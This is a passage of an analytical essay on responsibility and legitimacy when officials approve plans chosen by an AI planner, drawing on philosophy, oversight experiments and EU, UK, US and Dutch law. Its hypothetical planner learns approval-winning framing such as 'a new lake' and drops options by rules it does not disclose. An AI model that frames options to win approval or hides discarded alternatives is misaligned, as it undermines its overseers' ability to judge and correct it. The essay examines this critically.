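In *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*, Blomberg argues that someone who intentionally creates the conditions for another person's free action, and thereby causes it, can be "fully (but not necessarily solely) blameworthy" for it. The director did this to the members who believed him. They may deserve little or no blame themselves, although the flood still resulted from their votes and the farmers can still ask them why they voted as they did.

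Compensation, unlike blame, has to be divided among the parties. If the farmers lost $12 million, the payments should add up to $12 million, so it makes sense to ask what percentage a supplier should pay. But even if the supplier pays half, that doesn't halve the blame the chair would have borne if she had acted alone.

### How responsible do approvers feel?

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) studied how the number of options affects people's sense of responsibility. In the study, 274 participants oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather. Each time, they saw six possible actions, and a simulated AI system greyed out any it marked as unsafe. This left six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group. Participants had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all.

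In each of the first nine emergencies, the AI left open an action that would save the drone. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

Participants whom the AI limited to one selectable action felt less responsible than those in each of the other groups. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly. Participants with one action also gave lower ratings for having caused the crash and for having been able to understand or foresee it. In the first nine emergencies, they made better and faster decisions than everyone else, while participants with two or four actions did no better than those with six.

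Participants rejected all the actions in under 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues suggest this was because rejecting everything couldn't resolve the emergency, which made it a "pseudo-choice". Refusing all three water plans would likewise be a pseudo-choice for the board if it left the region without enough water.

The experiment used a single question to measure how responsible people felt for a simulated crash with no real consequences. In the last round, no participant could have saved the drone, however many actions were available, so all had equal control over the outcome. People who had two or more actions still felt more responsible than people who had one, perhaps because they had learned from nine earlier rounds to expect that one of the actions would work.

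A supplier that wanted the board to approve the dam could take advantage of this by adding two plans that no sensible board would choose. The members might then feel as responsible as they would after a real choice, although they had only one plausible option. Faas and colleagues didn't test such a menu, but they warn that designers may be tempted to offer pseudo-choices, and they deny that approving one counts as effective oversight.

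Participants also held the AI and its developer responsible for the crash. Their ratings of the developer did not differ significantly between groups. The paper's abstract reports the same for the AI, but its results section reports a difference. Faas and colleagues object that blaming the AI treats it as a moral agent, which it is not according to most philosophical theories. If those theories are right, the farmers can't settle their complaint by blaming the planner and have to look for people who were responsible.

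### When nobody seems to be responsible

People looking for someone to hold responsible might sometimes find no one. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap in 2004. Walton (2026), in *The Decision No One Authored*, explains that such a gap can appear when a system learns from data and does something that nobody clearly intended or controlled. The planner's use of "a new lake" might be an example, because nobody at the supplier chose the phrase and the members didn't know what it concealed. In 2007, Robert Sparrow argued similarly that if an autonomous weapon committed an atrocity, its programmer couldn't have predicted the act, its commander wouldn't have chosen it, and the weapon couldn't justly be held responsible.

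Not everyone accepts that such gaps exist. As Walton describes the debate, Daniel Tigard thinks that existing practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to deal with new technology, and Maximilian Kiener thinks the usual problem is having too many responsible people. Kiener's view seems closer to the board's situation. The supplier chose to train the planner on approvals, the ministry may have certified it carelessly, and the members didn't ask what it had left out. Each bears some responsibility, though none of them intended the flood.

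The danger is that the person who approves will be held responsible only because they are the easiest to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when a system they had too little control over fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the people inside. An official who must approve fifty AI proposals a day could similarly protect the institution that bought the system by taking the blame for its failures.

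Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a standard in 2018 for keeping people properly connected to what a system does. They called it meaningful human control, a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons, and gave it two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts.
- **Tracing:** its behaviour can be traced to at least one person, among those who designed or use it, who has the appropriate moral understanding of what it does.

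The board's planner probably fails the first condition, because it would rank the dam first no matter how many farms the reservoir flooded. It may also fail the second, if nobody understands how its rule against plans with many small works affects the options it offers. A better planner would take the farmland into account, and the board could have an engineer who understood the planner's rules and could overrule it.

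### Control without an answer

Walton argues that even this would not be enough. His paper is a preprint by an independent researcher and has not been peer reviewed. Its main example is a recruiter who uses an AI system to rank job applicants. The system learned from the firm's past hiring records to predict who would be a "high performer". The recruiter can overrule it, its rankings follow the firm's stated reasons, and people at the firm understand how it works. Yet the firm got its definition of a high performer with the software and passed it on to the recruiter, and nobody ever decided whether it was the right standard for this job.

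Walton calls this an answerability gap. We can trace the decision to the recruiter and several other people, but none of them judged the terms on which she made it. The same could happen to the board's engineer. The planner took "secure" to mean enough water in 19 years out of 20. A farmer whose crops fail in the twentieth year may ask why that was good enough. The engineer can explain what the figure means and how the planner used it, but she can't give the board's reasons for accepting it, because the board never considered it.

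Walton's remedy is "authorship", a word he uses more narrowly than most people would. He means that somebody must exercise judgement, and answer for it, at five points: the system's ends, the standards for its outputs, how people check those outputs, the decision to act on them, and the final result. Different people can do this at different points. Without authorship, he argues, blame runs "downhill" to whoever gave final approval, who is often junior and easy to replace. He supports this with the hiring example and earlier writing on responsibility, but offers no data on whom institutions blame.

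A defender of meaningful human control could reply that if the hiring system's definition of merit is biased, the system already fails the tracking condition, because it isn't responding to the relevant moral reasons. Walton accepts this, but says that someone still has to decide which reasons are relevant. To show that authorship and meaningful human control are different standards, he describes a system that sorts customer support requests by how likely they are to escalate, using a definition of escalation that nobody disputes. The system meets both conditions for meaningful human control, but Walton says its operator doesn't exercise authorship if she never considered what standard a prediction should meet before she acted on it.

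But this example also suggests that his requirement is too strong. If a customer asks why another request came first, the operator can say that it seemed more likely to escalate, which is a good answer even if she had never thought about the definition before. The missing judgement matters much more when people could reasonably reject the terms, as with "high performer" or a definition of cost that leaves out farmland.

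Accepting a role can also make people answerable for terms they never set. A new chair takes on the job of explaining the board's decisions, including those her staff prepared and those her predecessors made. If the farmer asks her why one dry year in 20 was acceptable, he is asking the right person, even if she can only give the poor answer that the planner chose that figure. On this view, Walton's recruiter is answerable after all, but she has no good answer.

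Walton accepts part of this. He says a physician who uses AI to draft her notes didn't write her profession's standards, but adopted them when she entered a practice that holds her to them. He denies that a firm adopts a definition of merit merely by buying software that contains one. That may be right, but the chair can owe the farmer an explanation of the planner's definition even if the board never adopted it.

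A role can create this duty only if the person in it has enough time and power to carry it out. The chair can delay a vote and demand to see the rejected plans. The official with fifty approvals a day may be unable to do either, and might lose the job for trying. Holding that official answerable for every approval would make them a moral crumple zone, someone blamed for results they had little power to change.

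Accepting a role doesn't settle who is to blame either. If the supplier lied to the chair and she had checked its claims as well as she could, the farmers may have no reason to blame her. But her role makes it harder to use ignorance as an excuse because, unlike most residents, she had a duty to find out which plans the planner had dropped.

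## How does the law decide whether an approval is a real decision?

Courts and regulators often have to judge whether an approval was a real decision. An employee may confirm a refusal that a computer recommended, or directors may vote for a merger after a 20-minute talk. Lawyers have developed different tests for different kinds of case, and none was designed for a water board and an AI planner. But judges have used these tests to settle real disputes, so their consequences are easier to see than those of most philosophical definitions.

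### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. An organization might hope to avoid this rule by having a person act on the computer's result. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered such an arrangement between two companies in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case.

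SCHUFA is a German company that predicts how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what it knew about her. It told her her score and outlined its method, but said that the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the actual decisions.

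The CJEU held that calculating the score could itself be the decision. Article 22 applies if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and its effects are significant enough. The score met all three conditions because the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case said that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. EU law therefore prohibits such scoring unless an exception applies, such as a national law with suitable safeguards. The law firm Michalsons notes that the case went back to the German court to decide whether German law provides such an exception.

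The CJEU also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand a full explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank generally wouldn't have one. The dam's farmers face the same difficulty when they ask the board's chair about a definition that the planner chose.

The CJEU relied on how often bank employees follow the score, without examining how they think. That frequency is easier to prove but, like any acceptance rate, doesn't distinguish careful employees from careless ones. The difference hardly matters to OQ, since the score determines whether she gets the loan either way, but it matters much more for judging whether the employees decided anything.

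Article 22 wouldn't help the farmers challenge the dam, because it concerns decisions about individuals based on their personal data. It could apply later if, for instance, the board used an AI to score each farmer's application for a hardship payment.

### Reviews that are only symbolic

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three cases that drivers had brought against the taxi platforms Uber and Ola. In one, Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. The drivers lost significant income and, according to *April 2023*, WageIndicator's summary of the ruling, there had been no personal contact. The other two cases included requests for information about Ola's "fraud probability score" and about how Uber matched drivers with passengers and set prices.

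Uber argued that there was a human in the loop. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports that the judges looked at the facts and found the human reviews only symbolic. They also rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold information that would help explain the decisions. The law firm BDK Advokati, commenting on the deactivation case, concludes that a reviewer must have both the authority and the competence to change the result.

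Three of the four drivers in that case won information, while the fourth hadn't sufficiently shown that Uber was wrong to refuse the request. Metikoš (2023) writes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the court granted most of the drivers' requests across the three cases, and he discusses what this means for a "right to an explanation". A finding that nobody really reviewed a deactivation doesn't show that the driver was innocent.

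In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about €825 million for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator, CNIL. Uber said it would appeal, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It accepts that it suspended some accounts automatically, usually for a short time, but denies ever automating a permanent deactivation. A company that makes this defence needs records of what its reviewers did.

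### "Meaningful human involvement"

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* distinguishes real from symbolic review by treating a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. These provisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling produced the decision, and a minister can make regulations about which cases count.

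The consequences are milder than in the EU. British organizations may generally make significant decisions by computer if they inform people, hear their objections, and let them contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter rules apply to sensitive information, such as health data.

Parliament chose a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. If an official approved fifty AI proposals a day without reading them, his decisions would still pass this test as long as he had a "reject" button.

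The general test is harder to pass, at least as the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, interprets it. The draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists five things that the human should do or have:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
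- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- take account of the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects this for every decision about a person, so spot checks aren't enough. The review must also happen before the decision takes effect. The ICO gives an example of meaningful involvement in which a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and a manager looks at the records before deciding to issue a warning. The guidance is not yet settled. Consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that a statutory code is not expected to take effect before 2027.

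Designing a system doesn't count as involvement in its later decisions, but the ICO treats a simple rule differently. If a shop decides which payment cards to accept and a computer rejects the others, the shop made the decision to reject them. By the same reasoning, the water board would have rejected any plan that exceeded a cost limit it had set. But it didn't reject leak repair, because the planner dropped that option under a rule the board didn't know about.

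Many employers told the ICO that their recruitment software merely supported human decisions, but the ICO's evidence suggested that often no human was meaningfully involved, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. Even if a hiring manager chooses carefully from a computer's shortlist, the ICO's criteria suggest that the computer rejected the other applicants if nobody read their applications.

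Drivers are making a similar argument about the trips that Uber offers them. The collective claim in Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* is that automatically choosing which driver receives an offer is a prohibited decision, and so is automatically setting pay. Leaving someone out can therefore raise a legal issue when the options are people, or when a person loses access to work, but nobody can bring such a claim on behalf of a discarded plan for mending pipes.

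### Manipulation and oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers both the influence on a decision and the power to reject what a system recommends. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulative AI systems. A system falls under this ban if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
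3. They make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to somebody else, or is reasonably likely to.

A menu that described the farms as uninhabited scrubland would probably meet these conditions if the members would otherwise have voted against the dam. It wouldn't matter that the menu deceived the board but the farmers suffered the harm. The page about dry taps is less likely to meet them. If it frightened a member who would have voted for the plan anyway, it didn't change her decision, although Susser and colleagues would still call it manipulation.

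The word "effect" makes it easier to apply the rule to a planner that learned to write "a new lake" because the phrase wins approvals, since nobody need have aimed to distort the board's judgement. But the technique must still be subliminal, deceptive or purposefully manipulative, and the supplier could argue that an accurate phrase nobody chose is none of these.

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems, such as those that employers use for hiring, so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, interpret its outputs, and disregard, override or reverse them. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

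These duties don't apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duties may never cover the water board's planner. The list includes safety components in the water supply, but a program that compares investments up to 2050 is probably not one.

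Article 14 also mainly concerns what an overseer is able to do. A planner could come with excellent instructions and an easy way to reject its ranking, and the board could still approve the ranking without reading it. A separate article requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires anyone to show overseers the options the system discarded.

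### Approving what someone else has done

In the law of agency, someone who acts for another person without authority normally can't bind that person. But if that person later approves the act, which lawyers call ratification, she is bound as if she had authorized it from the start.

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, ratification doesn't bind someone who, without realizing it, didn't know the material facts. Suppose an employee signs a survey contract for the board without permission, and the chair approves it the next day. If the employee has hidden a clause that triples the price, the chair can say that she never ratified that contract. But if she approves a 60-page document knowing that she hasn't read it, a court may well conclude that she accepted the risk.

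The law doesn't recognize a computer program as an agent, so the doctrine applies to the planner only by analogy. Still, the exception for known ignorance weakens the board's position, because the members knew they hadn't seen most of the plans. On the other hand, ratification requires knowledge of the act being adopted, and a better plan that nobody proposed probably isn't a fact about the dam.

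### Whose will was it?

Someone can know all the facts and still be under another person's control. English courts deal with this through the doctrine of undue influence. In *Hall v Hall* (1868), the judge said that a person's will must be "the offspring of his own volition, and not the record of someone else's". He accepted that people making wills may be persuaded, and objected only to pressure that overpowers them without convincing them.

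*Allcard v Skinner* (1887) applied the doctrine of undue influence to gifts. A woman had joined a religious sisterhood and given it almost everything she owned. Its rules required her to obey the superior and restricted her from seeking outside advice. The judges thought that when she left, she could have recovered what remained of her property. But she waited about six years to sue, and most of them held that this was too late. They treated her delay as something like approval, because during those years she was free of the influence she had been under when she made the gifts.

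In 2001 the House of Lords reconsidered the doctrine in *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)*, which mostly concerned wives who had used their homes to secure their husbands' business debts. Lord Nicholls explained that a claimant can usually make a case by showing that she trusted the other person with her finances and that the transaction calls for an explanation, which the other side must then provide. He added that someone may fully understand a transaction and still be acting under another's influence. To protect itself, a bank should have a solicitor explain the risks to the wife at a meeting without her husband.

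The board trusts its planner much as these claimants trusted their husbands, and a dam that earns the supplier a fee might call for an explanation. Independent advice would help the board for the same reason, and an engineer who didn't work for the supplier might mention leak repair. But the doctrine applies to people whose will was dominated, and it is hard to find domination when the members debated three plans for an evening and felt free to choose any of them.

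### Directors who didn't inform themselves

*Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), a decision of the Delaware Supreme Court, resembles the board's case more closely. Jerome Van Gorkom ran Trans Union, a company whose shares were trading at about $38. He proposed selling it to the investor Jay Pritzker for $55 a share, a price Van Gorkom had suggested himself. In September 1980 he called a board meeting at short notice and described the deal in about 20 minutes. The directors approved it after roughly two hours, without studying the merger agreement or any valuation of the company, and without asking how he had arrived at $55.

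US courts usually apply the "business judgment rule", which protects directors from liability for decisions that turn out badly. The judges held, three to two, that these directors had lost its protection because they had been grossly negligent in failing to inform themselves of all material information reasonably available. The directors had argued that they relied on Van Gorkom's presentation, and that Delaware law allowed them to rely on reports. The majority answered that he knew too little about the deal for his presentation to count as a report, and that the directors should have questioned him.

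Shareholders had later approved the merger by a large majority, but that didn't protect the directors either. The court held that the vote couldn't ratify what the board had done because the shareholders hadn't received all the material facts.

The dissenting judges thought the majority had underestimated the directors, who were experienced and knew the company well. Their objection has some merit, since a short meeting can be enough for people who have thought about a question for years. A member of the water board who had spent a decade on leaks and reservoirs might need only two hours to consider the planner's menu.

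This test also comes closest to covering how the options were selected. The majority in *Van Gorkom* criticized the directors for failing to find out where the price came from, and doubted that other buyers had had a fair chance to make an offer. If the planner had kept its list of rejected plans, the list would have been reasonably available to the water board, and a court following *Van Gorkom* might have expected the members to ask for it. The members would have been harder to fault if the planner had deleted the list.

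### Authorship by adoption in copyright

Copyright law uses "author" in a different sense. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2: Copyrightability* (2025), the US Copyright Office concluded that adopting an AI's output as one's own doesn't make a person its author. With current systems, a prompt alone gives the user too little control over how the output expresses an idea. Revising the prompt many times and picking the best result doesn't change this, because the user has only produced more outputs to choose from. People can still claim copyright in what they add, including creative changes to an output or a creative arrangement of several outputs.

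The board can still be the author of its decision. Copyright protects original expression, so it depends on who determined the words or the image, but deciding is a different act. A publisher who prints a libellous book decided to publish it and may have to pay damages, even though someone else wrote it. Similarly, a board can decide to build a dam even if an engineer drew every line of it.

Still, picking one of three AI images doesn't show that a person shaped any of them. She contributed the choice, just as the board contributed a preference among three plans, whoever gets credit for the plans themselves.

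### What the tests leave out

Most of these tests depend on knowledge, a real power to refuse, or evidence that someone considered the decision, but the required combination varies. The table applies the tests to an approver choosing from a menu.

| Test | Knowledge | Power to refuse | Actual consideration | Omitted options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA | Not examined | Not examined | Doubtful if lenders nearly always follow the score | Not considered |
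| ICO's draft criteria | Of the system and relevant data | Authority to change the result | In every case | Relevant if the omission is itself a significant decision about a person |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Of the system's abilities and limits | Ability to override | Made possible, not guaranteed | Not mentioned |
| Ratification | Of material facts, or awareness of ignorance | Free to reject the act | Not always, since conduct can be enough | Probably not covered |
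| Undue influence | Not enough by itself | Free from domination | Must be the person's own judgement | May emerge through independent advice |
| *Van Gorkom* | Of what is reasonably available | Assumed | Required | Partly covered, through the duty to inquire |

Suppose the members spend a week studying accurate descriptions of the dam, the desalination plant and the pipeline. They understand in general how the planner works, debate each plan, and have the authority to refuse all three. They would do well on nearly every test in the table even though the planner had dropped the plan they would have liked best, because most of the tests check for deception, pressure or inattention, and controlling the agenda requires none of these.

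A court can ask whether a director read a merger agreement, but it can't easily ask which of the many other possible deals he should have heard about. Judges would also be reluctant to undo a contract whenever someone later thought of a better one. An AI planner reduces the first difficulty because it can record every plan it considered and the rule that eliminated each rejected one. A regulator could require the planner to show the strongest rejected plans, and wouldn't have to think of new ones.

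Even a perfect legal test wouldn't settle who is morally responsible, because lawmakers also have to consider cost, deterrence and who can afford to pay. After *Van Gorkom*, Delaware let companies adopt charters that spare directors from paying damages for careless decisions. If two boards approved the same merger equally carelessly, their shareholders would have equally good reasons to blame them, but only the board without such a charter would risk having to pay.

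## Does approval by officials or voters make an AI's plan legitimate?

A shareholder who distrusts a careless board can sell her shares, but the valley's farmers can't opt out of the reservoir. Everyone else in the region, including people who opposed it, will pay for it through their water bills. All of them can reasonably ask why the decision binds them. If the decision is legitimate, they have a reason to accept it even if they think it is a mistake.

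Suppose residents elect the water board and can vote its members out. The members approve the dam at a public meeting, following every rule. But none of them could have devised the plan or can check the planner's model of rainfall, demand and cost. How much their approval adds to the plan's legitimacy depends on where legitimacy comes from. In *What's So Rickety?*, Estlund (2005) distinguishes theories that rely on democracy's tendency to produce good decisions from theories that rely on the fairness of its procedures. Philip Pettit argues that legitimacy requires the people to control those who govern them.

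### Results, procedure or control?

Joseph Raz set out a "service conception" of authority in *The Morality of Freedom*. On this view, a person normally has authority over someone who would do better at what she already has reason to do by following that person's directives than by acting on her own judgement. The region's residents already have reason to save water, share the cost of supplying it and avoid ruining their neighbours. If they do this better by following the board's plans than by each working out what to do, those plans bind them, even when the board gets one wrong. The reasons include moral ones, so a farmer may have to accept a plan that is bad for him.

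By this standard, the members needn't be able to check the plan. A board that defers to a reliable planner could have more authority than one that relies on its own understanding of hydrology. But if the planner is so reliable, residents might as well obey it directly, and it is hard to explain what the vote adds. Raz's partial answer is that only a body with real power can get a whole region to act together. The board can raise charges and buy land, while the planner can't. He also held that a directive must at least be presented as someone's view of what people ought to do. If the planner has no views, the board's vote would supply one. Yet the members could meet both requirements even if they approved every plan without reading it.

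Raz excluded matters on which it is more important that people decide for themselves than that they decide well. What to give up for a secure water supply may be one of these. Similarly, Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing best doesn't give anyone the right to be in charge. Even someone who cares only about results would struggle to apply Raz's standard here, since nobody will know until about 2050 how well the plan has served the region.

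Theories of fair procedure start from the fact that residents will keep disagreeing about dams. If each resident has an equal vote for the board, and the board decides by majority, the procedure has treated the losers as equals. On this view, board members' ignorance of hydrology doesn't count against the dam's legitimacy, just as voters' ignorance doesn't invalidate an election.

Estlund objects that a lottery would be just as fair. The board could pick one of the three plans at random, which would favour nobody. Most people would be appalled, which suggests that they value public debate partly because they expect it to produce better decisions. Estlund also rejects the comparison with a person's right to make her own mistakes, because the victims of a public mistake often didn't choose it. If a majority cuts taxes so deeply that urban schools fail, the students suffer for a choice that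 other people made.

A defender of fair procedure can answer that a vote gives everyone's judgement equal weight, while a lottery gives it none. This answer casts doubt on the dam decision, because the residents' judgement, exercised through the board, affected only the choice among three plans. The planner had already eliminated 397 others by rules that no resident had a chance to dispute. If procedures matter because they give weight to people's judgement, the early stages have to be fair as well as the final vote.

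In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit argues that people are unfree whenever someone has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their lives, even if that person never uses it, as with a slave who has a kind master. To avoid dominating its citizens, a government must use its power in a way that tracks "the welfare and world-view of the public" (quoted in Klosko, *Democracy and Liberty*, 2005). Pettit thinks citizens can control a government in two ways. Elections give them a role like an author's in making policy, and the power to contest decisions through hearings, appeals and courts gives them a role like an editor's.

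On Pettit's view, the board's inability to check the plan matters a great deal. Residents may control the board, but if the board can only approve or reject the planner's proposal, neither the residents nor the board controls the supplier, who could change how the planner weighs costs without anyone noticing. That power would be objectionable even if the supplier never used it. Residents would have more editorial control if a farmer could force the board to reopen the decision and have someone rerun the model with the farmland counted.

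Estlund doubts that popular control can replace good results as a source of legitimacy. He notes that in Pettit's own theory, democratic institutions protect people from domination only if they effectively promote the common good. So a defender of popular control also needs to show that it leads to reasonably good decisions.

### Who decides what "secure supply at least cost" means?

A board that can't check the planner's calculations might still claim to control the planner's purpose, because the members set the goal, a secure supply at the lowest cost, and the planner found the means. Henry Richardson's *Democratic Autonomy* (2002) gives the main argument against dividing the work this way, although he was writing about government agencies.

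As Klosko explains it, Richardson was attacking the view that a legislature adds up what individual citizens want, turns the total into goals, and leaves an agency to find the most efficient way of reaching them. No legislature can state goals that are both definite enough to guide the agency and flexible enough to suit changing circumstances, so the agency has to settle part of the goal as it works. This gives its officials the kind of arbitrary power that Pettit objects to.

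The board's goal has the same weakness. It doesn't specify whose land may flood, and the planner decided that when it left the farmland out of its definition of cost.

The goal also leaves open how much a drought in 2045 matters compared with a water bill today. Suppose extra storage would cost $40 million now and prevent $100 million of damage in a drought 20 years away. Planners usually discount a future loss by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At 2% a year, the damage counts as about $67 million today, so the storage is worth building. At 7%, it counts as about $26 million, which is less than the storage would cost. The choice of rate could determine whether people who are now children run short of water, but to the board it would look like a technical setting.

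Members who tried to fix this by giving the planner fuller instructions, such as a discount rate and a limit on how many farms may flood, would be guessing, because they don't yet know what each instruction would lead to. Suppose they set the limit at five farms, and the planner reports that the cheapest plan within that limit would double water bills. Some members will want to raise the limit, and others will discover that they care more about the farms than they had realized. Richardson (2000), in *The Stupidity of the Cost-Benefit Standard*, argues that intelligent deliberation requires people to be willing and able to reshape their aims as new information comes in. He thinks cost-benefit analysis can't serve as a general standard for public choices because it makes no room for this.

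Even if Richardson is right that people can't finish setting ends before anyone looks at means, they don't have to leave the ends to the planner. The planner could report how its ranking changes with the discount rate or the value of farmland, and the members could then revise the goal and have the planner search again. This might even be easier with a good planner than with a firm of engineers, which would charge for each new study. As with the rules that remove plans, the members need to hear only about assumptions that affect the result and that residents could reasonably dispute.

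Richardson wanted ordinary citizens to take part when agencies settle their aims. Since 1946, US law has required agencies to publish draft rules and receive comments, but he hoped people would go further and make "deep compromises" over the ends themselves. Klosko finds Richardson's diagnosis convincing but his remedy unrealistic. Many legislators don't read the bills they vote on, agencies produce tens of thousands of pages of rules a year, and the citizens who do take part often just want to keep a project away from their own homes. Participation would also take time that people might reasonably prefer to spend on something else.

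Estlund, defending a different democratic ideal, points out that a standard isn't wrong merely because people are unlikely to meet it. That answers Klosko's point about apathy, but not his point about time. Still, the region builds a reservoir perhaps once in a generation, so it is reasonable to ask people to spend a few evenings discussing whose land to flood, though it would be too much to ask this for every maintenance budget.

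### When the reasons don't settle the choice

Even if the members agree on a discount rate and count the farmland, they may find that neither the dam nor the desalination plant is the better plan. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, asks what AI could contribute to "hard choices" like this, assuming that it has no biases and draws correct conclusions from its data. He uses the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable but neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good. His example is someone choosing between becoming a physician, which represents helping others, and a philosopher, which represents the pursuit of truth.

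Parity differs from equality in how a small improvement affects the choice. If the dam and the desalination plant were equally good, saving another $10,000 on the dam would make it the better choice. But if the dam offers a century of cheap water and the plant lets a farming community survive, saving $10,000 probably won't make the choice any easier.

When options are on a par, an AI can't work out which one is rational to choose, because the existing reasons don't favour either. Chang thinks people can then drift or commit. They drift if they pick an option without endorsing anything about it, and commit if they put their will behind some feature of an option, which gives them a new reason to choose it. Villiger thinks AI can help people commit, for instance by suggesting a reason that they recognise and adopt as their own. Asking a chatbot which career is better and doing what it says wouldn't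 be enough to count as committing.

Framing can be especially powerful in a hard choice. If one plan is clearly better, the planner can flatter the other only by hiding a real difference, which someone may notice. If the plans are on a par, the members may commit to whichever feature the planner describes most vividly, and nobody could show them that they were mistaken. They might approve the dam if the description opens with cheap water, or the plant if it opens with the farming community, so the order of two accurate paragraphs would help decide what the region values.

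The members might still own that commitment, since they can adopt a reason that a planner worded. But Villiger is writing about individuals, and someone who commits to medicine commits only herself. The board is committing 40 farms, and its willingness to put cheap water first doesn't automatically give the farmers a reason to accept losing their land.

A planner can also hide that a choice is hard. If it scores the dam at 71 and the plant at 69, the members may think the question has an answer and that the planner has found it. Villiger argues that such mistakes restrict people's autonomy by overlooking situations in which they should become authors of their own decisions. Learning from past behaviour makes the mistakes more likely. Someone who commits to tennis over football will choose tennis again next time, just as if she had always preferred it. In the same way, a planner trained on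 old minutes might treat reservoirs as the board's preference, when earlier members had committed to them and the present members are free to reconsider. Villiger suggests programming AI to flag possible cases of parity, such as choices where the values differ in kind and neither outweighs the other.

Not everyone thinks parity exists. Some philosophers attribute hard choices to missing information, others to vague comparisons or incomparable values. If the problem is missing information, a better planner might eventually resolve these choices.

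### Influence over the whole public

The board could decide that a choice between values belongs to the residents and hold a referendum. More people would then have approved the plan, but the AI's framing would also have reached more people. In *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy*, Christiano warns that hypernudging, filtering (in which algorithms select what people see) and microtargeting (in which they aim messages at narrow groups) can polarize voters and undermine public deliberation. These practices can also threaten political equality, because some people have the means to use algorithmic communication and the sophistication to resist manipulation, while others are vulnerable to it.

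In a referendum on the dam, a construction company might send each household a different message, while the farmers could afford only one leaflet. Everyone would still have one vote. But on the procedural view, the result binds the losers because the process treated them as equals, and unequal power to shape other people's votes weakens the claim that it did.

In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, Benn and Lazar (2021) consider the use of AI to collect people's data and target interventions that shape their behaviour. They argue that objections based on privacy, exploitation and manipulation are each more convincing as complaints about social structure than as complaints about how one party treats another. Suppose an AI planner calls a proposed reservoir "a new lake". The phrase might change so few votes on any one board that no member has much to complain about. But if one supplier's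 planner serves several hundred boards, the phrase could affect where a whole country builds its reservoirs, and nobody would have voted to give the supplier that power.

Lazar calls automated systems that exercise power over people "automatic authorities". According to Ji, they exercise authority by forming the set of options, since they influence which futures institutions recognise as realistic or responsible. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), Lazar argues that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to tell whether those in power are using their power legitimately. Officials who rely on AI must therefore be able to explain their decisions, including the part the AI played. The board needn't explain every calculation, but it would fail this requirement if it couldn't tell residents why leak repair had disappeared.

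### Does someone have to bear the moral weight?

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) argues that some decisions require a human who owns them, even if experts agree that the AI's answer is right. People facing life in prison, or the refusal of a life-saving treatment, deserve a decision from someone who appreciates what it means for their particular lives. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. She connects it to the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, which people deserve simply because they are moral agents. She thinks AI can't show this respect, partly because it lacks self-consciousness and doesn't share human vulnerability. She concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that public deliberation should settle which ones.

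Susienka also thinks that people harm themselves by handing over such decisions. A judge who has to sentence the person in front of her has a reason to keep asking whether the law is just. Citizens who leave difficult judgements to AI may stop feeling responsible for their society.

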